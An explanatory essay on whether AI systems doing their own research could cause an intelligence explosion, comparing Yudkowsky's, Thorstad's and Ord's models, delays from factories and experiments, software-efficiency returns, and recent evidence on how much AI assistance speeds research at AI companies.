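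Even 0.2 may overstate how much harder the work became. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when more people do research at once, they are more likely to duplicate one another's work by accident. It also cites an estimate that about half of this apparent duplication is instead a fall in average ability, because the most able people become researchers first. Either way, the added staff contributed less than their numbers imply. If twice as many researchers did only 1.41 times as much work, the effective *v* would be 0.1, and the 87 months would shrink to 65.

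Yudkowsky goes further and suspects that, in science generally, social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. If so, the extra researchers would have added nothing, and difficulty would have risen only enough to offset better tools. He also gives a less cynical explanation, that later science is harder, and the 18-fold figure is consistent with both.

Research spending includes equipment as well as salaries, so if companies bought more computing for each engineer, Bloom and colleagues' measure counts some of that computing as extra researchers. Subtracting both *a* and *v* then counts part of the tools' contribution twice, and the estimated date of the explosion is too late.

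On the other hand, the difficulty may now be rising faster than its average rate since 1971. *Below the Surface* (2026) notes that chipmaking costs rise exponentially as features shrink, and that features are now approaching the scale of atoms, where electrons leak through barriers by quantum tunneling. The paper considers these two causes hard to separate in the 18-fold figure, but they have different consequences for the model. Rising costs might continue smoothly and leave *v* near 0.2, while a physical limit would flatten the research curve no matter how fast researchers thought.

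### Thorstad's use of the same figure

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) treats the 18-fold rise as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first, so each later catch takes longer. His other examples include drug development, where each billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

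A defender might answer that artificial researchers won't become less productive as human researchers do. Thorstad partly agrees, since one reason for the human decline is the difficulty of handling large stocks of knowledge, which machines do well. But he argues that the main problem lies in the research task itself and remains whoever does the work. He adds that even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

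Under the equation, the difficulty remains, as he says, because *p* has the same value before and after the researchers move onto computers. But to prevent an explosion, the decline also has to outpace the gain in speed. If computers become 1,000 times faster, with *v* = 0.2 and no effect from tools, the next doubling takes about four times as much work as the first. With *a* = 0.5 as well, it takes about 126 times as much. The researchers work 1,000 times as fast, so even in the second case the doubling takes only about an eighth as long as the first.

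Chips are a poor example for Thorstad's purpose, because an 18-fold rise in research effort produced an improvement of about 3 million-fold. Technology as a whole is better evidence for him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites another estimate by Bloom and colleagues, that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technological progress stayed roughly constant. The world's general level of technology improved nowhere near a millionfold over that period, so a given improvement in it required a much larger increase in research than a similar improvement in chip density.

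Thorstad is also writing about growth in intelligence, which the equation leaves out.

### Can history reveal the effect of tools?

If faster tools had a large effect, one might expect computing to have improved at an accelerating rate, and over very long periods it did. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found that progress became much faster around the Second World War. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. It rejected a constant doubling time in all six, but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

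This acceleration is weak evidence that computers sped up research. The engineers who built the first electronic computers had none to help them, so the break around the war must have had other causes, such as the move to electronics and wartime spending. A long series that includes mechanical calculators and modern chips can show shrinking doubling times just because a fast technology replaced a slow one. Research staff also grew, perhaps faster in some periods than in others.

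Steady growth is no more informative. We can use it to estimate *p* + *a* + *v* very precisely, at close to 1. Even if progress had sped up by half while computers became a million times faster, the sum would be only about 1.03. But we can't use it to determine how the total divides between *p* and *a*. With *v* = 0.2, all three combinations below produce exactly the same past.

| Effect of tools (*a*) | Difficulty exponent (*p*) | Infinite speed once researchers run on computers |
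|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 87 months |
| 0.8 | 0 | Never |

If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate and *p* + *a* is below 1, growth in computing speed settles at whatever rate makes the three exponents add up to 1, so the fact that they do in each case needn't be a coincidence. When computing speed gets ahead of its trend, the work becomes harder faster than the tools improve, and growth slows down. When computing speed falls behind, growth speeds up.

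In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered two other reasons for exponential growth. One was that Intel's progress depended strongly on its computers, whose own growth might keep Moore's law on track. The other was that it depended on them only loosely, and perhaps customers cared about percentage improvements, so Intel spent just enough to achieve a certain percentage. Growing staff is consistent with either view. All of these explanations produce a similar curve, so we can't tell from the curve which is right.

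Measuring *a* would require changing researchers' tools without changing the problem they are working on. A chip company could give randomly chosen teams computers twice as fast. If *a* is 0.012, those teams would finish less than 1% sooner. If it is 0.5, they would finish 29% sooner, which should be easy to see. But the experiment would miss the effects of better tools on everyone outside those teams. The closest thing to a natural experiment was the stall in serial speeds after 2004, but it affected only one kind of tool.

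### What the equation assumes

The value of *a* depends on how much faster or slower tools become. With computers 100 times faster, the hypothetical engineer who spends 30% of the time waiting for simulations would work about 1.4 times as fast, which implies an *a* of 0.08. With computers 100 times slower, the same work would take about 31 times as long, which implies an *a* of 0.74. For a very small change in either direction, *a* is 0.3, the share of time spent waiting. The value of 0.3 fits the historical record best if engineers kept running larger simulations and so always waited about 30% of the time.

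This problem affects how we interpret the past more than it affects the forecast. When researchers run on computers, their minds and tools speed up together, so their pace is *s* under any formula in which doubling both speeds doubles the pace. The value of *a* matters for estimating how much rising difficulty faster tools used to hide. If human thinking had become the main constraint and faster tools had stopped helping much, they would have hidden little of that difficulty in recent years, and the result would be closer to Yudkowsky's.

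A more serious assumption is that thinking accounts for everything that tools don't. Research also depends on experiments and factories, which may not speed up when thinking or tools do. We can allow for this by giving thinking its own exponent *b* in place of 1 − *a* and keeping the rest of the work at a fixed speed. The steady doubling of the past still requires *p* = 1 − *a* − *v*, but once the researchers run on computers, d*s*/d*t* is proportional to *s*^(1+*b*−*v*). A singularity then occurs only if *b* is greater than *v*, and it comes after 26/(*b* − *v*) months.

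The assistance elasticity has dropped out of the formula and matters only because the more research depends on tools, the less it can depend on thinking. Yudkowsky's guess that better computers would hardly have helped Intel therefore doesn't show that faster engineers would have helped a great deal, since factories could have limited the gains from both. With *v* at 0.2, speed becomes infinite after 260 months if *b* is 0.3, even if *a* is close to zero, but never does if *b* is 0.2 or less.

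## What faster thinking cannot shorten or replace

In the equation that gives thinking its own exponent *b*, fast enough thinking can always make up for slow factories. If *b* is 0.3, making researchers think a million times faster speeds up research about 63 times, even if factories don't speed up at all. But faster thinking may not make up for a real delay. If a wafer, the disc of silicon that becomes a batch of chips, has to spend six weeks in a factory, the researchers will wait six weeks for it no matter how fast they think.

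Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* largely to show that such delays determine whether a model can have a singularity. His central quantity is the generation time, the calendar time needed to get from one generation of better computers to the next.

### Generation time and doubling time

A loop that doubles computing speed in one month has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two months, but the second loop's generation time is twice as long. In Yudkowsky's 36-month sum, each generation is exactly one doubling, so doubling time and generation time shrink together. The continuous version has no generation time, because the researchers use each improvement immediately.

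Ord illustrates a feedback loop that grows in steps by imagining a microphone 30 meters from its own loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, and the volume jumps each time it does. People often can't hear steps this short, so a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. A loop in computer research can take months or years, so its steps are too long to ignore.

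If every generation takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount of speed. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum. In Yudkowsky's model, speed grows continuously at a rate proportional to its own square, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. If speed instead increases by its square once per generation, and each generation takes a fixed time, growth is doubly exponential but speed stays finite at every date.

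A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many smaller and smaller steps. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy it, because they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink toward zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

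The gains from all the generations must also add up to infinity, though they needn't get larger. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if both conditions hold. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* of a year, there is no singularity, even when each generation multiplies the current speed *s* by 2^*s*. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to the speed, a singularity occurs after about 100 years, even though the first million generations add only about 14 to the speed.

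### A month that never shrinks

Suppose the first doubling takes 17 months of thought and one month of simulation. The researchers run on the computers, so their thinking time halves with each doubling. The simulation always takes a month, because each new chip needs twice as much computing to simulate and the computers are twice as fast. Harris described something similar at Intel, where faster computers handled more complex designs without shortening the design cycle.

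The doublings then take 18, 9.5, 5.25 and 3.1 months, and later ones approach one month. Growth becomes up to 18 times as fast as it was with human researchers, but there is no singularity. The first three doublings take 32.75 months, compared with 31.5 in Yudkowsky's sum, so an outside observer might not notice the fixed month until it made up most of the doubling time.

The table shows what happens with longer fixed delays, always starting from a first doubling of 18 months.

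| Fixed time in each doubling | First four doublings, in months | Speed 1,000 times the start | Speed a million times the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | 36 months | 36 months |
| 1 month | 18, 9.5, 5.25, 3.1 | 44 months | 54 months |
| 3 months | 18, 10.5, 6.75, 4.9 | 60 months | 90 months |
| 9 months | 18, 13.5, 11.25, 10.1 | 108 months | 198 months |
| 18 months | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 180 months | 360 months |

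A fixed delay of one month per doubling makes little difference in practice. At one doubling a month, computers become about 4,000 times faster every year. If physical limits stopped progress at a million times the starting speed, the researchers would reach that limit 18 months later than in Yudkowsky's sum. The delay prevents infinite speed, but physical limits would prevent it anyway. A fixed delay of nine months matters much more, because growth could then never be more than twice as fast as it was with human researchers.

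A model without a singularity can even reach a given speed sooner than a model with one. If the month of simulation shrinks by 10% with each doubling, the model has a singularity after 44 months, and computers reach a million times their starting speed after about 43. If the simulations instead take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there is no singularity, but computers reach a million times their starting speed in less than 38 months.

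Simulation could also get harder faster than computers improve. If it took 10% longer with each doubling, the doubling time would shrink to about two months and then lengthen again. It would return to 18 months after about thirty doublings, when computers were a billion times faster.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. He describes an explosion that starts at the exponential rate set by human research, accelerates while generation times fall, and continues at a much faster exponential rate once they can't fall further. Growth then levels off as it approaches other limits. In the example with the fixed month, growth likewise speeds up from a doubling every 18 months to a doubling every month.

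He also warns against inferring a singularity from accelerating growth. If some measure of progress grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but would still be finite at every date. Kurzweil also preferred models without a singularity. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, he said it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

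### Factories and overlapping work

The fixed month limits growth to one doubling a month only because each doubling requires a separate month. Suppose instead that one month of simulation is enough for a chip of any speed. Researchers who think 64 times as fast as humans do 64 months of research in that month, enough for about three and a half doublings. They then think about 750 times as fast as humans, and the next month's research is enough for more than forty doublings. Each generation still takes a month, but speed now doubles in less than a day on average. So researchers could compensate for a fixed delay by making bigger improvements each time, unless the delay grows with the size of the improvement.

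Some delays are much longer than the weeks needed to manufacture each chip. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They think the production loop has the longest delays because it requires new factories, which take years to build. Ord gives a rough figure of decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest features on current chips.

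Computing speed kept doubling on schedule even though some of these delays are longer than 18 months, because chip companies overlap their work. They can design one generation while a factory for the previous one is under construction, and equipment makers can start on a new kind of machine many years before anyone needs it. A long delay therefore needn't slow an existing trend, but it does postpone the benefit of faster researchers, since their ideas have to go through the same factories before researchers can run on the resulting chips.

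Ord suggests modeling fixed delays with an equation in which growth depends on the system's earlier state. Suppose every discovery takes two years to reach the researchers' own computers, but they can work on any number of discoveries at once. For the first two years after the researchers move onto computers, the old trend continues, because all the new chips come from earlier human research. After four years computers are about 12 times faster, compared with about 6 on the old trend. After six years they are about 1,500 times faster instead of 16, and within another two years the modeled speed exceeds any plausible physical limit. The fixed delay rules out a singularity, but a two-year delay postpones very fast growth by only a few years. A twenty-year delay would leave the old trend unchanged for twenty years.

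This calculation is too favorable to fast researchers because it assumes they never need to learn from one chip before designing the next. If they had to manufacture and test each generation before starting the next, no work would overlap, and the table with fixed delays would be more accurate. Real research presumably lies between the two. How much a delay slows research depends on how often researchers must wait for results before they can continue.

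### Serial thought, sensors and hands

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that time, as an economic resource, provides "serial causal depth", meaning the number of events that can happen one after another. Some discoveries have to come before others, so nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine.

Yudkowsky takes Intel as evidence. The company spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have hired twice as many researchers, though not easily, to try to produce each new generation of chips in half the time. It didn't, and Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its largest future returns from discoveries that would build on others not yet made. Shulman offered another explanation, that Intel was waiting for discoveries made outside the company.

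Computers can perform far longer sequences of steps than brains can in the same time. Neurons fire so slowly that anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in a row. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a 2013 processor performs about 10^14 events in sequence in a day. If people had made one remark every five seconds for the last 150,000 years, they would have made only about a hundredth as many remarks. A single event in a processor is much simpler than a remark, but the comparison shows why a mind on a computer might think so much faster. Factories can't run such long sequences, because a process with a million manufacturing steps in a row would take far too long.

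Sensors and the tools that handle physical objects have improved more slowly than computers. Yudkowsky concludes that if these trends continued, the researchers in his 36-month sum would soon have to wait for clumsy robotic hands to perform their experiments. He points to high-energy physics, where accelerators are slow and expensive to build, and to astronomy, where thinking twice as fast might only make people more frustrated by limited telescope time. Theoretical mathematics, by contrast, depended almost entirely on the speed of human thought when he wrote.

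He then argues against extending those trends. As long as human brains set the pace, people have little incentive to build much faster instruments, but if instruments became the bottleneck, investment would move to them. He points out that most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which he takes as evidence that instruments usually aren't the bottleneck. In astronomy and particle physics, where apparatus does set the pace, nobody would leave it idle overnight.

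The reader of the 2013 report who had proposed amending Yudkowsky's premise wasn't convinced by this. In the reader's laboratory, every computer often ran optimization programs all night. But computing held up the research for only about a week a month, so infinitely fast people with the same computers would have finished a month's work in about a week. The example doesn't show that faster people would have gained little, because the overnight runs used time when people were asleep anyway.

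Another commenter described a laboratory where faster thinking would have helped much less. The team spent about three months designing and building an experiment and almost a year collecting data round the clock. Infinitely fast thinking would have shortened the project from about 15 months to 12 at best. Others mentioned particle physics experiments that researchers watch in shifts, and programs that start in the afternoon and finish the next morning. Faster computers would finish the programs sooner but wouldn't make particles collide more often.

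The overnight test also can't measure how much instruments or computers contribute. A computer may sit idle because it finished in a second what would have taken a person a year. Making it faster wouldn't help much at that moment, but the research might still be impossible without it. Fast thinkers would change which part of the work holds up the rest, so researchers could soon be waiting for equipment even in laboratories that now close at night.

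### Ways round the delays

Yudkowsky concedes that moving investment to better instruments takes time. Building new sensors and robotic tools takes longer than rewriting a program, so it could slow the growth of intelligence, much as delayed neutrons slowed the growth of the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. The delay would matter as long as fast researchers could achieve only so much without new data or new ways of acting on the world.

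His answer depends on how much fast thinkers could do with what already exists. He imagines a civilization of them in a locked box with a slow internet connection, drawing every inference they can from the available data and looking for the quickest route to better tools. In the thirteenth century, even a superintelligence might have needed a long time to build advanced tools. In the modern world, it could use large scientific databases and order custom proteins from laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours. A mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human would experience those 72 hours as more than 8,000 years, but only three days would pass in the outside world.

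Yudkowsky suggested that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, then molecular nanotechnology (machines built from molecules) would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately, and molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. This doesn't refute him, because he had in mind an AI that could also design proteins and plan how to use them. But AlphaFold also relied on more than pure thought, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

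An AI could also avoid waiting for new chips by improving its own programs or moving onto more existing computers. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100 times its value in a year with one that returns 1.001 times its value in an hour. If the second can be repeated every hour, it returns about 6,300 times its value in a year. He therefore expects an AI to build chip factories only after it has exhausted the quicker options.

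Ord expects less from the quickest loops. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives an AI model its instructions and tools, might take only seconds, while designing a better way to train the model takes months. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so an AI that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably run out of improvements soon. In comparing returns, Yudkowsky assumes that the quick improvements keep producing gains, whereas Ord expects the gains to run out unless slower parts of the system improve too.

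### Fast minds and better minds

Even with no delays, the doublings that sum to 36 months would produce only a speed explosion, and Yudkowsky says that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. By 2013 he no longer thought this scenario was important in practice, because he expected better cognitive algorithms (methods of thinking) to matter more than speed. He notes that humans didn't come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons. He kept the example because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

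Yudkowsky makes the point about quality by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large, but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Organ size can change quickly under strong natural selection, so if size alone had been enough, human intelligence would probably have evolved much sooner. No number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He informally ranks three kinds of improvement: adding more minds brings the smallest returns, larger or faster minds bring more, and better-designed minds bring the most.

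His comparison is about numbers of chimpanzees, but it seems to apply to speed as well. It is hard to believe that a chimpanzee would discover algebra even if it thought a million times as fast.

Yudkowsky considers at length the objection that humans surpass chimpanzees mainly because they can share abstract knowledge, so that each generation builds on the last. If this ability appeared only once, after our ancestors crossed some threshold, further increases in intelligence might bring nothing comparable. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such thresholds but doubts that so young a species has already crossed all the important ones. The objection also supports the view that faster thinking matters, because if human success came mostly from accumulating knowledge over time, researchers with a thousand times as much time should be able to accumulate far more.

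Speed can replace quality of thought in principle, but only by simulating a better thinker. Yudkowsky notes that some people probably can't understand linear algebra. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulation would understand linear algebra, though the person writing on the tape still wouldn't. Someone would also have to supply the instructions for the simulation, since speed alone doesn't provide them.

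Better algorithms gave a later chess program a large advantage over Deep Blue, even on much slower hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on the Elo scale used in chess, with Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on a computer that performed about a fifth as many operations per second. If the two ratings are comparable, Rybka would score about 95% against Deep Blue. More computing power also improves a chess program, but each equal gain in rating requires multiplying the power again.

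Speed and quality could also grow together, as in Chalmers's example, where each machine is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. If no generation could take less than a month, both would stay finite, but intelligence would still roughly triple every year once each generation took a month.

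Chalmers's 10% assumes a numerical scale for intelligence, and Ord points out that nobody has agreed on one. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Both descriptions are correct, so the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale.

Many recent economic models avoid this problem by measuring an AI's computational efficiency instead of its intelligence. Ord says such models describe an explosion of labor, since each unit of computing does more work without the AI becoming more intelligent. He considers them something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on its intelligence. But an unlimited supply of efficient labor might still lack important abilities. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Where no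 such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited computing.

A quantity can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system reaches 100% reliability on some kind of task. Similarly, as computing speed goes to infinity, the time a computer needs for a fixed calculation goes to zero. This is physically impossible, but it would be less impressive than infinite intelligence. The researchers would get instant answers to every calculation they knew how to set up, but they would still have to work out which calculations were worth doing. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

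### What speed alone could do

There is a strong historical argument that speed alone would transform research. Yudkowsky says that the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is mostly time. One economic historian has suggested that natural selection made British people more conscientious before the Industrial Revolution, but Yudkowsky treats this as a small qualification. People with roughly the same brains went from medieval technology to computers because they had a thousand years to build one discovery on another. Researchers who thought a thousand times as fast would have that much thinking time in one year.

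Researchers who did a thousand years of thinking in one year would not necessarily make as much progress as people made in the past thousand years. Those years also included many experiments, improvements in instruments, and a large increase in the number of researchers. Someone who had spent those centuries thinking in a closed room would not have discovered the electron. But researchers today could start from existing measurements and use existing laboratories when thought alone wasn't enough.

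Ord makes the more modest case that a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year, with no singularity and no change in the shape of the curve. He thinks even this could be dangerously fast. Yudkowsky thinks fast minds might spend time waiting for their instruments, but that the total wait might not look very long to an outside observer.

Fast researchers could also try to design better minds, which would connect a speed explosion to the intelligence explosion that Good described. If human scientists could solve that problem in a thousand years of thinking, researchers a thousand times as fast could solve it in one year, plus the time for any experiments they couldn't speed up. Speed wouldn't be enough if the problem required an idea that no human could ever have. Yudkowsky observes that all the future technologies we can now imagine seem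 within reach of human-level abstract thinking. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and people could hardly imagine a technology beyond their understanding.

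## AI systems as assistants in AI research

In 2008 Intel's engineers used computers to simulate and check their chips but did the thinking themselves. AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. In a laboratory that depends on them, a better AI model shortens some of the thinking as well as the wait for results. Such a laboratory falls between Yudkowsky's two cases, researchers who use computers and researchers who run on them, and where it falls depends on how much of the research people still have to do themselves.

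### When machines do part of the research

Economists study this situation as partial automation. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work to study AI that improves AI. Models of this type divide the work into many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If every task is necessary, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress.

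Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and researchers spend five of them writing code. If AI removes 80% of the coding time, the project takes six weeks. Coding is then five times as fast, but research is only 1.67 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would take five weeks. A second improvement of the same size would cut the coding from one week to one working day, but make research only another 15% faster. As with the engineer who waits for simulations, the assistance elasticity falls as the tool improves, here from 0.5 to 0.17.

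Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became a new bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

A faster computer only finishes its old tasks sooner, but a more capable AI model can also take over tasks that people used to do. Suppose the first generation of improvements takes 18 months of human work, each generation halves the human work needed for the next, and the machines' share takes almost no time. The total is then 36 months, as in Yudkowsky's sum, even though everyone involved thinks at ordinary human speed. So the sum doesn't strictly require researchers who run on computers, as long as the human share keeps shrinking toward zero. If people always had to do 1% of the original work, each generation would take at least five and a half days.

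The tasks that are hardest for AI will limit how far the human share of the work can shrink. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. But it argues that this advantage may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

### Better software on the same chips

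In the 18-month model, every step needs a new generation of chips. AI researchers can also improve software, which can run on the computers they already have. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms alone cut the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, the training time halved about every nine months.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that this loop could produce an explosion even if the number of chips stayed fixed. It assumes AI systems that can do every task in AI research. Companies could soon run far more of these systems than there are leading human researchers today, so progress would speed up at once. It would keep accelerating only if the extra research that better software allows on the same chips outweighed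 the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

Ord sets out the algebra in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The amount of AI labor *L* is computing power *C* multiplied by the software's efficiency *A*:

*L* = *C* × *A*

Doubling efficiency therefore doubles the research staff without any new chips. If we put this into Jones's growth equation and keep computing power fixed, we get

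d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Here *k* is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson estimate this return from past growth rates. They judge that efficiency has doubled about every six months, a compromise between an estimate of eight months for training language models, from the research group Epoch AI, and an informal estimate of about four months for running them. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of human researchers, which puts the return above one.

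Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If efficiency doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, which implies a return between 1.26 and 2. At 1.26, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, provided researchers don't duplicate one another's work. If the first doubling took a month, efficiency in the model would become infinite after about seven and a half months. But the estimate is sensitive to the doubling time. Epoch's range for the doubling time of training efficiency is five to 14 months, and at 14 months the return is below one for either rate of staff growth, so progress would slow down.

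The critics' objection to the 18-month figure applies here in a different form. Much of the data on software efficiency comes from years when AI could do little research, so these growth rates include help from computers but hardly any from AI assistants. Researchers had many more chips for experiments each year, yet Eth and Davidson measure research effort by counting people. They therefore attribute to researchers some progress that the extra chips helped produce. On fixed hardware, that help would stop growing.

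### Experiments need computing power

Eth and Davidson accept that limited computing power is an obstacle. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new AI model could take months, which sets the time between generations much as a factory does for chips. They answer that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, and could continue to do so.

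Suppose the return is 1.26 and computing for experiments makes up a fixed share of research effort. If the computing needed per experiment falls as fast as efficiency improves, experiments don't slow the loop at all. If it never falls, progress accelerates only if experiments make up less than about a fifth of the effort.

Their real share is probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of training AI models, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If these figures are right, a software explosion needs experiments to keep getting cheaper.

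Small experiments may not be a good substitute for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that the efficiency of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements apparently help only when researchers have a lot of computing power.

The economists illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips. If real algorithms behaved like this, automated researchers could keep making discoveries that nobody had enough computing power to use.

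Nobody has yet measured how well extra research labor can replace experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, but their results were inconclusive. A company could measure it by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

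OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes some incidental evidence that computing power was scarce at the company. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because of security concerns. In the following week, the computing used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used more computing on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. They evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, although the figures don't show how valuable those experiments were.

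AI assistants also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. As that share rises, a smaller share is left for experiments, including those the agents might suggest.

### What people produce with AI

The only randomized evidence here comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. In early 2025 it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite this trial when they say that estimates of AI's help with engineering at the time were not conclusively above zero.

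In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated their productivity gains from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, because AI systems had improved a lot between the two. But the developers in the trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust the survey.

Anthropic has published larger figures about its own work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

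Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But if Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, Claude did not bring the next AI model four years closer.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway, which makes it a better measure of research output than a count of lines of code. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate their gains from AI.

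Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work without people in any area. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as workplace chat messages on Slack.

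The 26% gives only an indirect estimate of the speedup. Assuming that the percentage refers to working time, research would be about 35% faster if the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old pace. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

According to OpenAI's measurements, by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to the total.

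OpenAI's data show more modest results. Its agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

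### Can AI choose the next step?

In most of these examples, people still choose the problem. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful path. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

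This test favors the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage, because the earlier and later models were tested on the same cases.

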